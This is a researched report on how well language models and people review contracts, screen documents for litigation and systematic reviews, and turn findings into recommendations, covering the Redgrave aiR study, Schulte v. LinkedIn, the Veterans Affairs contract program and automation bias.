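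A contract might refer to "the data-protection terms in Schedule 4" but have no Schedule 4. A model asked only whether the contract mentions data protection could correctly answer yes, even though the terms are missing. Asking for the clause that sets out the data-protection duty makes the gap less likely to be overlooked, and gives the contracts assistant a passage to read.

A list can't cover what its author never thought of. If the supplier has added a large fee for early termination, none of the three questions will reveal it. To find it, someone has to read the whole contract for anything unexpected. A model may be more useful for this than for finding omissions, because the fee is in the text.

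### Subtle flaws in contracts

Omissions in contracts can be very expensive. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, cite a contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

To test whether models can detect flaws in contracts, researchers used a language model to plant flaws in real ones, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were of five types: ambiguous wording, omissions, inconsistent use of terms, structural faults such as broken cross-references, and contradictions. Each type was divided into flaws that conflicted with the law and flaws that conflicted with another part of the contract, making ten categories.

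In the simplest test, a model received the original and the altered contract and had to say, yes or no, whether there was a discrepancy. On one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed ones, but fewer than half of its answers were right because it reported a discrepancy almost every time. In a harder test, models had to name the law that a flaw violated, and even the best model was right less than 14% of the time.

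Omissions were not consistently harder to detect than other flaws. This seems to contradict Fox and colleagues, but the result is weak evidence either way, because a model that flags nearly everything will appear to catch every type of flaw equally well.

CLAUSE is also a poor guide to current systems. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and two fast, inexpensive Gemini models, and much stronger models are now available. Three language-technology researchers, none of them lawyers, checked a quarter of the planted flaws.

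The simplest test also gave the models an unnecessary job, because both versions were available and a differencing program would have found every change exactly. The hospital should use such a program whenever it has an earlier draft, and leave the model or the lawyer to judge which changes matter.

### How well people do

People miss a lot too. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary-care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which suggests that only about 20 took part.

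Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They tentatively conclude that machines, unlike people, are worse at catching omissions than factual errors. That may be right, but the physicians had no source document to check the drafts against, which could have made factual errors unusually hard to spot.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, suggests instead that omissions may be particularly hard for people to find, because they have to recognize what is absent. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who did have the source document found 50.4% of omissions. By any of these figures, people miss about half of the omissions or more, so the contracts assistant should work from the hospital's three questions as well.

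Rare defects are probably even harder to catch. A reviewer who has just read a hundred sound contracts has little reason to expect a flaw in the next one and may read it less carefully.

An AI checker's flags are also less trustworthy when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose the four-stage method, with its 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms, checks 1,000 notes. If 300 of them have an omission, it will flag about 74 of those and 19 complete notes, so four flags in five are right. If only 10 have an omission, it will flag two or three of those and about 27 complete notes, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. People may then stop taking the flags seriously. Some of the Portuguese reviewers lost confidence in their tool after errors that were mostly minor or false alerts.

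## Screening large collections for relevant documents

Screening means comparing every document in a collection with one criterion. For example, if a supplier sues a hospital and demands every email about the cap on its liability, someone has to compare each of the hospital's 300,000 emails with that request.

Screening is a special case because nobody plans to look again at the documents that fail the comparison. If a reviewer marks an email as relevant, a lawyer will probably look at it again, if only to check whether it is privileged, and can correct a mistake. When the reviewer marks an email as not relevant, the comparison is also the decision to set it aside, and a junior lawyer or a program often makes it. Systematic reviews have the same problem, because researchers screen titles and abstracts first and read in full only the studies they keep.

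### Three ways to screen

In the oldest method, attorneys read and label every document. They follow a protocol, a few pages to dozens of pages long, in which senior attorneys explain what counts as relevant.

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, is the general name for methods in which software predicts which documents are relevant. A widely used form, continuous active learning, relies on a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort documents. It works as a loop:

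1. Reviewers label some documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. The classifier finds patterns in those labels and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Reviewers read and label the documents at the top of the ranking, and the classifier learns from the new labels.
4. The loop continues until reviewers find so few relevant documents that more reading isn't worth the cost.
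5. Reviewers read a random sample of what is left. If it contains few enough relevant documents, nobody reads the rest.

Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish* calls the last step an elusion test, where elusion is the share of discarded documents that should have been kept. Grossman and Cormack reported in 2011 that two forms of technology-assisted review (TAR) were more effective than having people read every document. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved TAR.

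A language model needs no labeled examples to learn from. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 on a live legal matter, observes that a review protocol is much like a prompt, so lawyers could give the model the instructions they already write for people. Relativity, which makes document-review software, sells a tool called aiR that works this way. Lawyers write the criteria in ordinary language, and Relativity advises testing them on documents that people have already reviewed. The tool then labels every document and supplies a reason and citations to the text, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains. People can read everything it flags, or only samples.

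Some documents never reach the model. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a case in which 142,915 of 891,527 documents (16%) were ineligible for the AI tool aiR because they had too little or too much text, were the wrong type of file, or were unreadable. Unless someone plans another way to review such documents, they drop out without being assessed.

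A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) suggests combining the methods by using a language model to flag documents and continuous active learning to decide which flagged documents people should read first.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with Relativity's older active-learning tool. Both workflows covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry papers. The relevance criterion was deliberately difficult. *Results Are In*, a summary by the study's lead author, Keeling, explains that a document about opioid sales was relevant only if it also had evidence of compliance with federal requirements, or of violating or recklessly disregarding them.

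*Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the 24 reviewers who used the older tool did not know they were part of a study. Cimplifi, which produced the paper, also ran the human review. One lawyer wrote and tested the instructions for aiR. An expert then labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and marked 73 as relevant.

| Measure | aiR | Older tool with reviewers |
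|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Attorney time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

In the sample, aiR found 64 of the 73 relevant documents and the reviewers found 47. But aiR also flagged more documents in total, about 224 compared with about 120 for the reviewers. The difference in recall is unlikely to be due to sampling, since the 95% confidence intervals (78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the reviewers) don't overlap.

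### Who had the final say

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the headline figures are not directly comparable. The 64.4% for the older workflow counts a document as found only if the software sent it to a reviewer and the reviewer then marked it as relevant. The 87.7% for the aiR workflow counts a document as soon as the tool flagged it, so it measures the software alone.

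Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman the data. Because the reviewers had eventually labeled all 45,004 documents, it was possible to work out the recall of each tool under either rule:

| Who had the final say | aiR | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

Switching tools changes recall by about 5 points in the top row and 9 in the bottom row, while changing who makes the final decision shifts it by about 28 points for aiR and 33 for the older tool. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have achieved recall much above 64% if they made the final decision.

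The older tool reached 97.2% by sending reviewers 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, so the figure doesn't show that it is better than aiR. Handing over all of those documents unread would catch nearly everything relevant, but only about 9% of them would be relevant by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman accept that this would probably be disproportionate. aiR flagged only about 10,000 documents, so even with reviewers making the final decisions, it would have saved them a great deal of reading while losing about five points of recall. Cormack and Grossman's own version of continuous active learning found more relevant documents than either tool for any given amount of reading.

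They also tested a cheaper automated method, in which a classifier learned from the reviewers' labels on 2,000 documents and then labeled the rest. Its results were about as good as aiR's, and its labels matched the expert's more closely than the reviewers' own labels did. The savings are mostly on software, though, since labeling 2,000 documents at the Redgrave team's pace would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours of attorney time for aiR.

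There is still a case for giving reviewers the final say on some documents, because they removed many irrelevant ones, which made precision higher in their workflow. Grossman and Cormack had noted in an earlier exchange with Keeling that manual screening after a classifier raises precision but lowers recall. The hospital could keep much of both precision and recall by letting reviewers confirm that a flagged email is relevant, but having them send it to a senior lawyer if they want to reject it. That would take up senior lawyers' time, and nobody tested it here.

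The team's own quality check also missed the reviewers' wrong rejections. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the check put recall at 100%. It used the standard method of sampling the documents that the team had set aside, so it could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Worse, each wrong rejection went back into the software as an example of an irrelevant document. The figures in the table imply that reviewers had already opened about 24 of the 26 relevant documents missed in the expert's sample.

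Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman devised continuous active learning, and Keeling's summary appeared on Relativity's blog. The dispute predates generative AI. Grossman and Cormack (2021) objected that an article by Keeling and colleagues had compared a classifier alone with a classifier followed by human review, and treated this as a comparison between machines and people.

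Keeling and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the October reanalysis. *Testing AI's Promise For Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling and Hanke, 2026) returned to the subject on October 1, but apparently before the reanalysis came out. Keeling and colleagues could reasonably answer that law firms choose between whole workflows, and that few firms would let the older tool hand over three quarters of a collection unread. Their original study is good evidence that aiR beat one team using one tool, but poor evidence that language models recognize relevant documents better than older software does.

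Even the narrower result may not hold in other cases. The study covers one legal matter and one set of instructions, which remain confidential. The opioid lawsuits were also so widely reported that a language model may have learned about them in training.

### When reviewers disagree

All of these recall figures treat one expert's labels as the truth, but the expert was not entirely consistent. Keeling reports that the expert re-examined 151 documents he had marked as irrelevant and aiR had flagged, this time seeing the tool's reasons, and changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody made the expert reconsider the documents he had marked as relevant, and that no second expert judged whether the ten changes were correct or he had only found the tool's reasons persuasive.

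Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers with overlap, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant, divided by the number marked by at least one of them. In the Redgrave sample, the expert marked 73 documents and aiR flagged about 224, with 64 on both lists. The two lists together contain about 233 different documents, so the overlap is 64/233, or about 0.275.

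Overlap is a stricter measure than the percentage of matching labels because it ignores the documents that both reviewers reject. The expert and aiR gave the same label to about 83% of the sample, mainly because most of the documents were irrelevant and easy to reject.

Cormack and Grossman collected these values from the Redgrave data and earlier research:

| Whose labels | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and the junior reviewers | 0.322 |
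| Redgrave's expert and aiR, counting documents it rated marginal | 0.275 |
| Redgrave's expert and aiR, leaving those out | 0.421 |
| A retired analyst and each of two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| The original reviewers in a Justice Department inquiry and each of two later teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One archivist judging the same documents at different times | 0.602 to 0.806 |

An overlap of 0.3 between professionals is therefore normal, and even one person's repeated judgments of the same documents fall well short of 1. Under the stricter reading of its labels, aiR agreed with the expert more than the human reviewers did. The argument over recall tends to obscure this advantage.

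An "accuracy" figure for screening measures agreement with a particular person's labels. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior reviewers had marked as relevant. His recall would be only 39% if it were measured against their labels, but that wouldn't show that he was bad at his job. Accuracy depends on whose labels are used, so figures from two studies with different experts are hardly comparable.

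In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that an estimate of recall is valid only if the person who labels the documents works independently of the review process being tested, which seldom happens in litigation. They propose mixing blind assessments into the review.

Some disagreements between language models and researchers come from an unclear criterion. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines the cases where the two disagreed in six software engineering reviews. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. A clearer criterion would have settled that case, but it would not have helped with a diabetes paper that a model included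 because the paper mentioned open-source software.

### A test in which nobody found everything

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared nine attempts to screen the same 1,131 records. The records came from a review of how people interpret one another's gaze, a subject on which keywords are little help. The lead researcher screened all the records, four trained students split the screening among themselves, and language models screened the full set seven times. The researchers then obtained the full text of 859 records and judged 316 of them eligible.

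None of the nine attempts found all 316. The table shows some of these attempts, along with pairs that kept a record if either member did.

| Who screened | Eligible records found | Share of all records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | 82.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4, in batches of about 100 | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 66.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, in batches | 83.9% | 56.7% |
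| GPT-5.4 in batches, run twice | 87.3% | 48.5% |
| Lead researcher and GPT-5.4 in batches | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| Lead researcher and students | 98.1% | 57.2% |

The same model did much worse when it received all the records in one file, so the choice of model alone is a poor guide to how well a screening process will work. Repeating the process exactly also gave different answers. The two batch runs of GPT-5.4 had almost identical recall, but they disagreed on 94 records, and 29 eligible records were kept in only one run.

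In the gaze review, pairing the lead researcher with GPT-5.4 raised recall from about 83% to 97%, but in the Redgrave reanalysis, adding reviewers to aiR lowered it from 88% to 59.5%. The results differ because the two used different rules to combine human and AI answers. The gaze review kept a record if either the person or the model selected it, whereas the Redgrave reanalysis kept a document only if both the tool and the reviewer selected it, so either could discard it.

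Keeping every record that either the person or the AI selects means more reading later. The lead researcher and GPT-5.4 together kept 648 records, compared with 477 for the lead researcher alone. The increase can be far larger if one screener is indiscriminate. In one of the reviews studied by Mäntylä and colleagues, the researcher selected 33 of 445 papers. Three models selected 43 when all three had to agree, but keeping any paper selected by either of two models would have left 228.

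In the gaze review, two people performed slightly better than a person paired with a model, but took much more time. The lead researcher spent almost 20 hours screening, and the students spent 27 hours between them. A batch run of GPT-5.4 took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention.

The recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers did not look up the full texts of the 209 records that all four chosen screening attempts had rejected. A later model run kept 13 of those records, and a second look at their abstracts showed that two should have gone forward. The lead researcher also judged every full text, which may favor the lead's own screening. The lead had earlier removed 4,160 other records by title alone, and nobody measured how many eligible studies were among them.

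### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

Figalová and colleagues conclude that a language model should not exclude records by itself unless researchers have validated it for the task. American litigants have already gone further. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by subscribers, LinkedIn said in May 2026 that it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use the AI tool aiR to filter out irrelevant documents. There were 204,444 documents to review. After the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final calls on relevance, and that people would check samples from each label category.

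The subscribers asked for three orders, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of them in a ruling filed on July 1:

- **To stop LinkedIn from using search strings before aiR.** The subscribers had not shown that the strings were deficient, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) notes that they did not claim to have objected when LinkedIn disclosed them. The judge told the two sides to discuss the strings and allowed the subscribers to come back if they could not agree.
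- **To make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of 19 employees.** Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the judge considered the burden disproportionate.
- **To make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool.** An existing order in the case required LinkedIn only to disclose that it intended to use TAR, and the judge treated aiR as a form of TAR. To investigate an opponent's search process any further, a party must first point to a specific deficiency. The size of the collection was not enough.

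The judge did not rule on whether a language model may make the final decision on relevance, because the subscribers never challenged that part of the plan. The judge also did not find that aiR was accurate, or hold that a court could never order a party to disclose such figures. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result in *Schulte*. Peck (2026), a retired magistrate judge who wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR), in 2012, calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final calls on relevance, while acknowledging that nobody contested the point (*Court greenlights generative AI for document review*). Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, stress that the court did not declare that it was approving AI. Their reading is safer.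 Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) had said in January that no authority declared this use of generative AI reasonable. Strictly speaking, *Schulte* does not declare it reasonable either.

A British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review and described the technology as a supplement to human review, according to ComplexDiscovery.

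For more than a decade, TAR software has discarded documents that nobody has read. But the ruling requires the subscribers to have evidence of a specific gap before they can see LinkedIn's elusion figures, even though those figures would be among the best evidence of one. Samples of aiR's labels also can't be used to find what the search strings removed, because those documents never reached the tool. And if LinkedIn did hand over its figures, they might be misleading, as the Redgrave team's 100% was.

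The subscribers would have been in a better position if they had negotiated for the figures before the review began. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) cites another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of document review.

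## Recommending an outcome

After the comparison, the hospital knows that the $2 million cap and the 30-day notice period pass and that the data-protection clause is missing. Somebody still has to judge how much the missing clause matters, weigh the drawbacks of insisting on it, and propose what to do.

### Three recommendations from the same findings

The same three findings can support different recommendations:

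- **Approval.** The supplier delivers bed linen and never handles patient data, and the hospital will run out on Friday. If the hospital's policy allows exceptions, a reviewer could reasonably propose signing now under an exception and adding the clause later.
- **Renegotiation.** The supplier runs the appointment system, so it will see patient records. The clause is a standard one that the supplier will probably accept, and the reviewer proposes sending the contract back.
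- **Refusal.** The supplier has already rejected the clause twice, and a competitor offers the same service with the clause for slightly more money.

The findings don't include the facts that distinguish these cases, and the contract doesn't include most of them either. The reviewer also needs to know how much weight to give each fact. The hospital's rule sets one of these weights in advance by not letting a generous cap make up for a missing clause. It is harder to write a rule for how much extra to pay a competitor.

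A list of possible actions helps too. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security sorted more than 17,000 contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other". According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, its component agencies then recommended whether to terminate each contract fully or partly, renegotiate it, let it expire or leave it alone. Because the category and the proposed action were separate, a low-priority contract was not automatically canceled.

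The department's results also show that reading the contract is not enough, because even a careful reading doesn't reveal what the department buys through other contracts. The department reported more than $10.5 billion in potential savings, about 95% of it from ending 30 contracts for IT services and equipment. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the department was still buying the same things through other contracts, at a cost of more than $1.7 billion in 2025 alone.

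### Finding a fact without using it

A recommendation can also fail to reflect something in the document. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested whether a language model that can find a fact also takes it into account.

The researchers started with the annual reports of 12 American companies. For each company they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They checked that the paragraph fitted the rest of the report, and wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to put in its place. The model then had to recommend whether an investor should buy, hold or sell.

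The researchers measured the disclosure's influence as

influence = *D*(risk) − average of *D*(neutral 1), …, *D*(neutral 5)

where *D* is the probability that the model assigns to "sell". If that probability is 40% with the risk paragraph and averages 37% with the neutral ones, the influence is 3 percentage points.

Liu and Liu condensed each company's material into a short filing, then lengthened it with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. The filings ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest were about the size of a full annual report. The added text gave the model no good reason to change its judgment. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model directly what the filing said about the risk.

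These are the results for their main model, a fairly small one called Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the added text placed before the filing:

| Length in tokens | Influence on "sell" (percentage points) | Companies for which the model could state the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 |

Inserting any paragraph shifts a model's answer slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure this effect. At 32,000 tokens and above, the risk disclosure had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph, though the model could still state the amounts involved when asked.

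In another test, the researchers wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In short filings, the mildest and worst versions differed by 23 points in their effect on "sell". In the longest filings, the gap was only 4 points. The model still ranked 79% of pairs correctly, down from 93% in short filings, but its recommendation barely reflected how much worse one risk was than the other.

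Larger models did better. In one with 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the main model, the effect started at 10.5 points and fell to 3.4 at full length. Liu and Liu also tested a commercial model, qwen3.8-max, by asking for the probability that the company would default within a year. The disclosure raised its estimate by 6.1 points in short filings and 3.2 in the longest, where the effect was no longer distinguishable from that of an irrelevant paragraph. With only 12 companies, the decline could have been due to chance. Liu and Liu didn't test any of the strongest models available in late 2026, in which the effect may persist in much longer filings.

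Because the risk paragraphs were artificial, the researchers also removed real disclosures from 20 actual filings. For the 27-billion-parameter model, removing a disclosure from a short excerpt changed the "sell" probability by an average of 3.7 points, though the margin of error just included zero. Removing it from the complete filing had no effect, even though the model could retrieve all 20 disclosures. This result is harder to interpret because other information in a complete filing might justify giving one disclosure less weight, an explanation that the main experiment rules out.

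### What restored the influence

Liu and Liu then changed what the main model had in front of it when it made its judgment:

| Material available for the judgment | Influence at 2,000 tokens | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The filing alone | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| The model's notes on each section, without the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The filing and an exact copy of the risk paragraph | 0.2 | 1.3 |
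| The filing and a short, structured answer about the risk | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Summarizing in chunks is a common way to handle long documents. Here it removed the disclosure's influence, even in short filings, because the notes left the disclosure out. At 2,000 tokens, the disclosure was missing from all 24 sets of notes the researchers checked. The model had limited space for each section and filled it with whatever came first, such as revenue and expenses.

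In the method that worked, the system first asks the model what the filing says about the particular risk, including the amounts and current status. It then puts the answer immediately before the question about buying or selling, with the filing still available. At full length, the influence was 8.5 points when the unrelated text came before the filing and 5.5 when it came after. An answer written by the researchers worked equally well, so a person could supply it.

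More reasoning did not help qwen3.8-max, the only model on which Liu and Liu tested it. None of the three levels of reasoning effort restored the disclosure's influence in the longest filings, and in short filings reasoning reduced that influence from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9.

They also looked for the cause inside the main model, which carries facts forward both by attending to the original words and by keeping a running summary of fixed size. Replacing the summary with one from a neutral filing removed about 65% of the disclosure's influence, even though the model could still attend to the paragraph. Blocking attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48%. A longer document leaves less room in the summary for any one fact, which may be why the influence fades. A question that names the risk can still direct attention to the right passage.

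The structured answer made the disclosure about four times as influential in short filings, but that is not necessarily an improvement, because Liu and Liu had no independent measure of how much a given risk ought to matter. Asking about one risk just before the judgment could make the model give it too much weight. Someone also has to know which risk to ask about, though the hospital's rule already names three things to check.

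### Testing a recommendation

If a vendor shows the hospital that its tool found the liability cap in 50 out of 50 contracts, that is good evidence about extraction but not about the tool's recommendations. Liu and Liu's main model had a perfect retrieval score, yet its recommendations did not reflect what it had retrieved. A buyer who tests only extraction could approve a tool with the same fault.

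The hospital can test the recommendation by changing one fact at a time. It could take a contract that the tool recommends approving, delete the data-protection clause and run the tool again. If the tool still recommends approval, it has failed, even if it reports that the clause is missing. The hospital should also change something irrelevant, such as the supplier's street address, and check that the recommendation stays the same.

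These tests need complete contracts, including schedules and amendments, because a tool that passes on a two-page extract may fail on a 90-page contract. They should also vary the size of the problem. A cap of $900,000 and a cap of $50,000 both break the hospital's rule, but the lower one calls for a firmer response.

### Language models as manuscript reviewers

Peer review of scientific papers is another test, because reviewers turn a long list of strengths and weaknesses into a score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave 165 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference to two older models with publicly available weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large.

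On a scale of 1 to 10, human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. From the text alone, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When the models also received the figures, their scores rose, with group averages of up to 8.1.

The human averages differ widely partly because Alharbi used the human scores to sort the papers into groups. The models' flat scores are more informative. A score of 7 from either model was almost no guide to whether human reviewers had liked the paper.

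Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. One type was a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results still reported 2.25. With ordinary instructions, the models caught 12.1% of the errors, and neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Adding an instruction to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures raised the overall detection rate to 22.2%. Supplying the figures made detection worse, and half the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

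In the study, a favorable recommendation from these models was poor evidence that a paper's claims agreed with each other. The study can't show whether human reviewers would have caught more, because none looked at the altered papers.

Attributing a paper to a prestigious university or an obscure one made almost no difference to its score. A recommendation should ignore affiliation, but this result is only weakly reassuring, because a model that gives nearly every paper a 7 will pass that test easily. The hospital should therefore consider both of its tests together, since a tool that always recommends approval would never change its recommendation because of a new street address.

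Adding another model to make the final recommendation did not help. Alharbi gave a model each pair of reviews and the full paper, and asked it to act as editor and accept or reject the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

### How far experts differ

Human recommendations are not a fixed standard either. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

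The overall disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed on which papers to accept, because most submissions are rejected and the committees could easily agree on many of those. If two committees each accept 24 of 100 papers and disagree about 24, only 12 papers are on both lists. The researchers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review.

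Insurance professionals differ widely as well. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurer that gave the same case files to different underwriters, who set the price of a policy. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average, which is the gap between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. Executives had expected about 10%. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the median difference was 43%.

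These figures will not carry over directly to a choice between approving, renegotiating and refusing a contract. But as with screening, the hospital should not judge a tool by how often it agrees with one person. It could have two or three lawyers independently recommend outcomes for the same contracts and see how often they agree. If they mostly disagree, the hospital's standard probably leaves too many questions unanswered, and a tool working from it will have to guess at the same ones.

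### The Veterans Affairs contract review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI tool with a vague standard in 2025. A presidential order had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had at least 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, wrote a program to pick out contracts to cancel and label them "munchable". He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of more than 2,000 contracts the program flagged.

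The trouble began before extraction, when the program gave the language model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the department already had under contract. The opening pages of a government contract contain little detail about the work.

The model extracted basic facts from this text, including the contract's total value. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The program sometimes had an outdated version of the contract, and the model sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica points out that public databases already had the correct values.

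The program then prompted the model to decide whether the contract was munchable, giving it the same 10,000 characters again instead of the extracted values. The wrong values and the wrong labels were therefore separate errors, and correcting a contract's value would not have corrected its label.

The label combined a judgment about how close a service was to patient care with a recommendation on whether to cancel it. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the model's instructions, which were to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or easy for the department's own employees to do. The instructions did not include a way to count layers or any information about what the employees had the time and skills to do. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices on both grounds.

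The error passed from step to step in one contract, which covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the facts it was meant to extract and correctly entered "not found" in every field. It then flagged the contract for cancellation anyway, on the grounds that there was no evidence of a link to patient care and on the assumption that the work was administrative. The instructions protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment", but the model had not identified the contract as such. The criteria had no category for contracts with too little information to judge, so the facts missing from the extraction step were treated as a reason to cancel.

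Other mistakes were unrelated to missing text. The instructions listed many kinds of audit and compliance work to spare, yet the model flagged many such contracts as "soft services". DOGE staff had also revised the instructions after earlier errors, but ProPublica found that every revision dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly.

The list of possible actions was also too short. The presidential order, quoted in Lavingia's *DOGE Days*, allowed agencies to "terminate or modify (including through renegotiation)" their contracts. The program's label had no option for renegotiation. The instructions did tell the model to flag maintenance contracts that seemed overpriced "despite being necessary", but didn't explain how to tell whether a price was reasonable.

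Lavingia accepted that the program made mistakes and blamed them on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said staff later corrected the values and the department canceled nothing without human review. The department called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said its contracting experts and senior staff checked contracts several times before canceling any.

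ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not show that the department canceled them because of the program's label, and ProPublica could not establish how many flagged contracts the reviewers had decided to keep.

The department's inspector general has since examined the wider effort to cut contracts. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that of 2,210 contract actions, the department terminated 435, terminated and then reinstated 100, and never terminated 1,675. The department responded that its "methodical and careful review process" had prevented any harm to veterans' care and benefits.

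The inspector general also found that the department had told Congress its canceled contracts were worth $120.9 billion. The 435 contracts it actually terminated were worth about $1.1 billion in total. Officials attributed the wrong values to a faulty dashboard and to employees unfamiliar with contracting terms, not to Lavingia's program.

Some of the hastiest recommendations came before the program existed. On February 21, 2025, more than three weeks before Lavingia started, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. Four days later, advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations although some reviews were unfinished. One of the contracts canceled that day paid for audits of invoices from companies that perform disability exams. The department reinstated that contract about six months later.

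## Deciding with an AI recommendation in view

Suppose the hospital's contracts officer opens a file that begins with "Recommend approval". The officer now only has to decide whether there is a good enough reason to disagree. That is a smaller task, and often a faster one, than working out from scratch what the hospital should do. But the officer may never consider alternatives such as renegotiating or refusing, which they would probably have thought about without the recommendation.

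Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

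The opposite error, underreliance, is to reject sound advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system identified every severe case of this heart-valve disease. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of these cases, yet their reporting changed little after they saw the system's advice, particularly among the most experienced.

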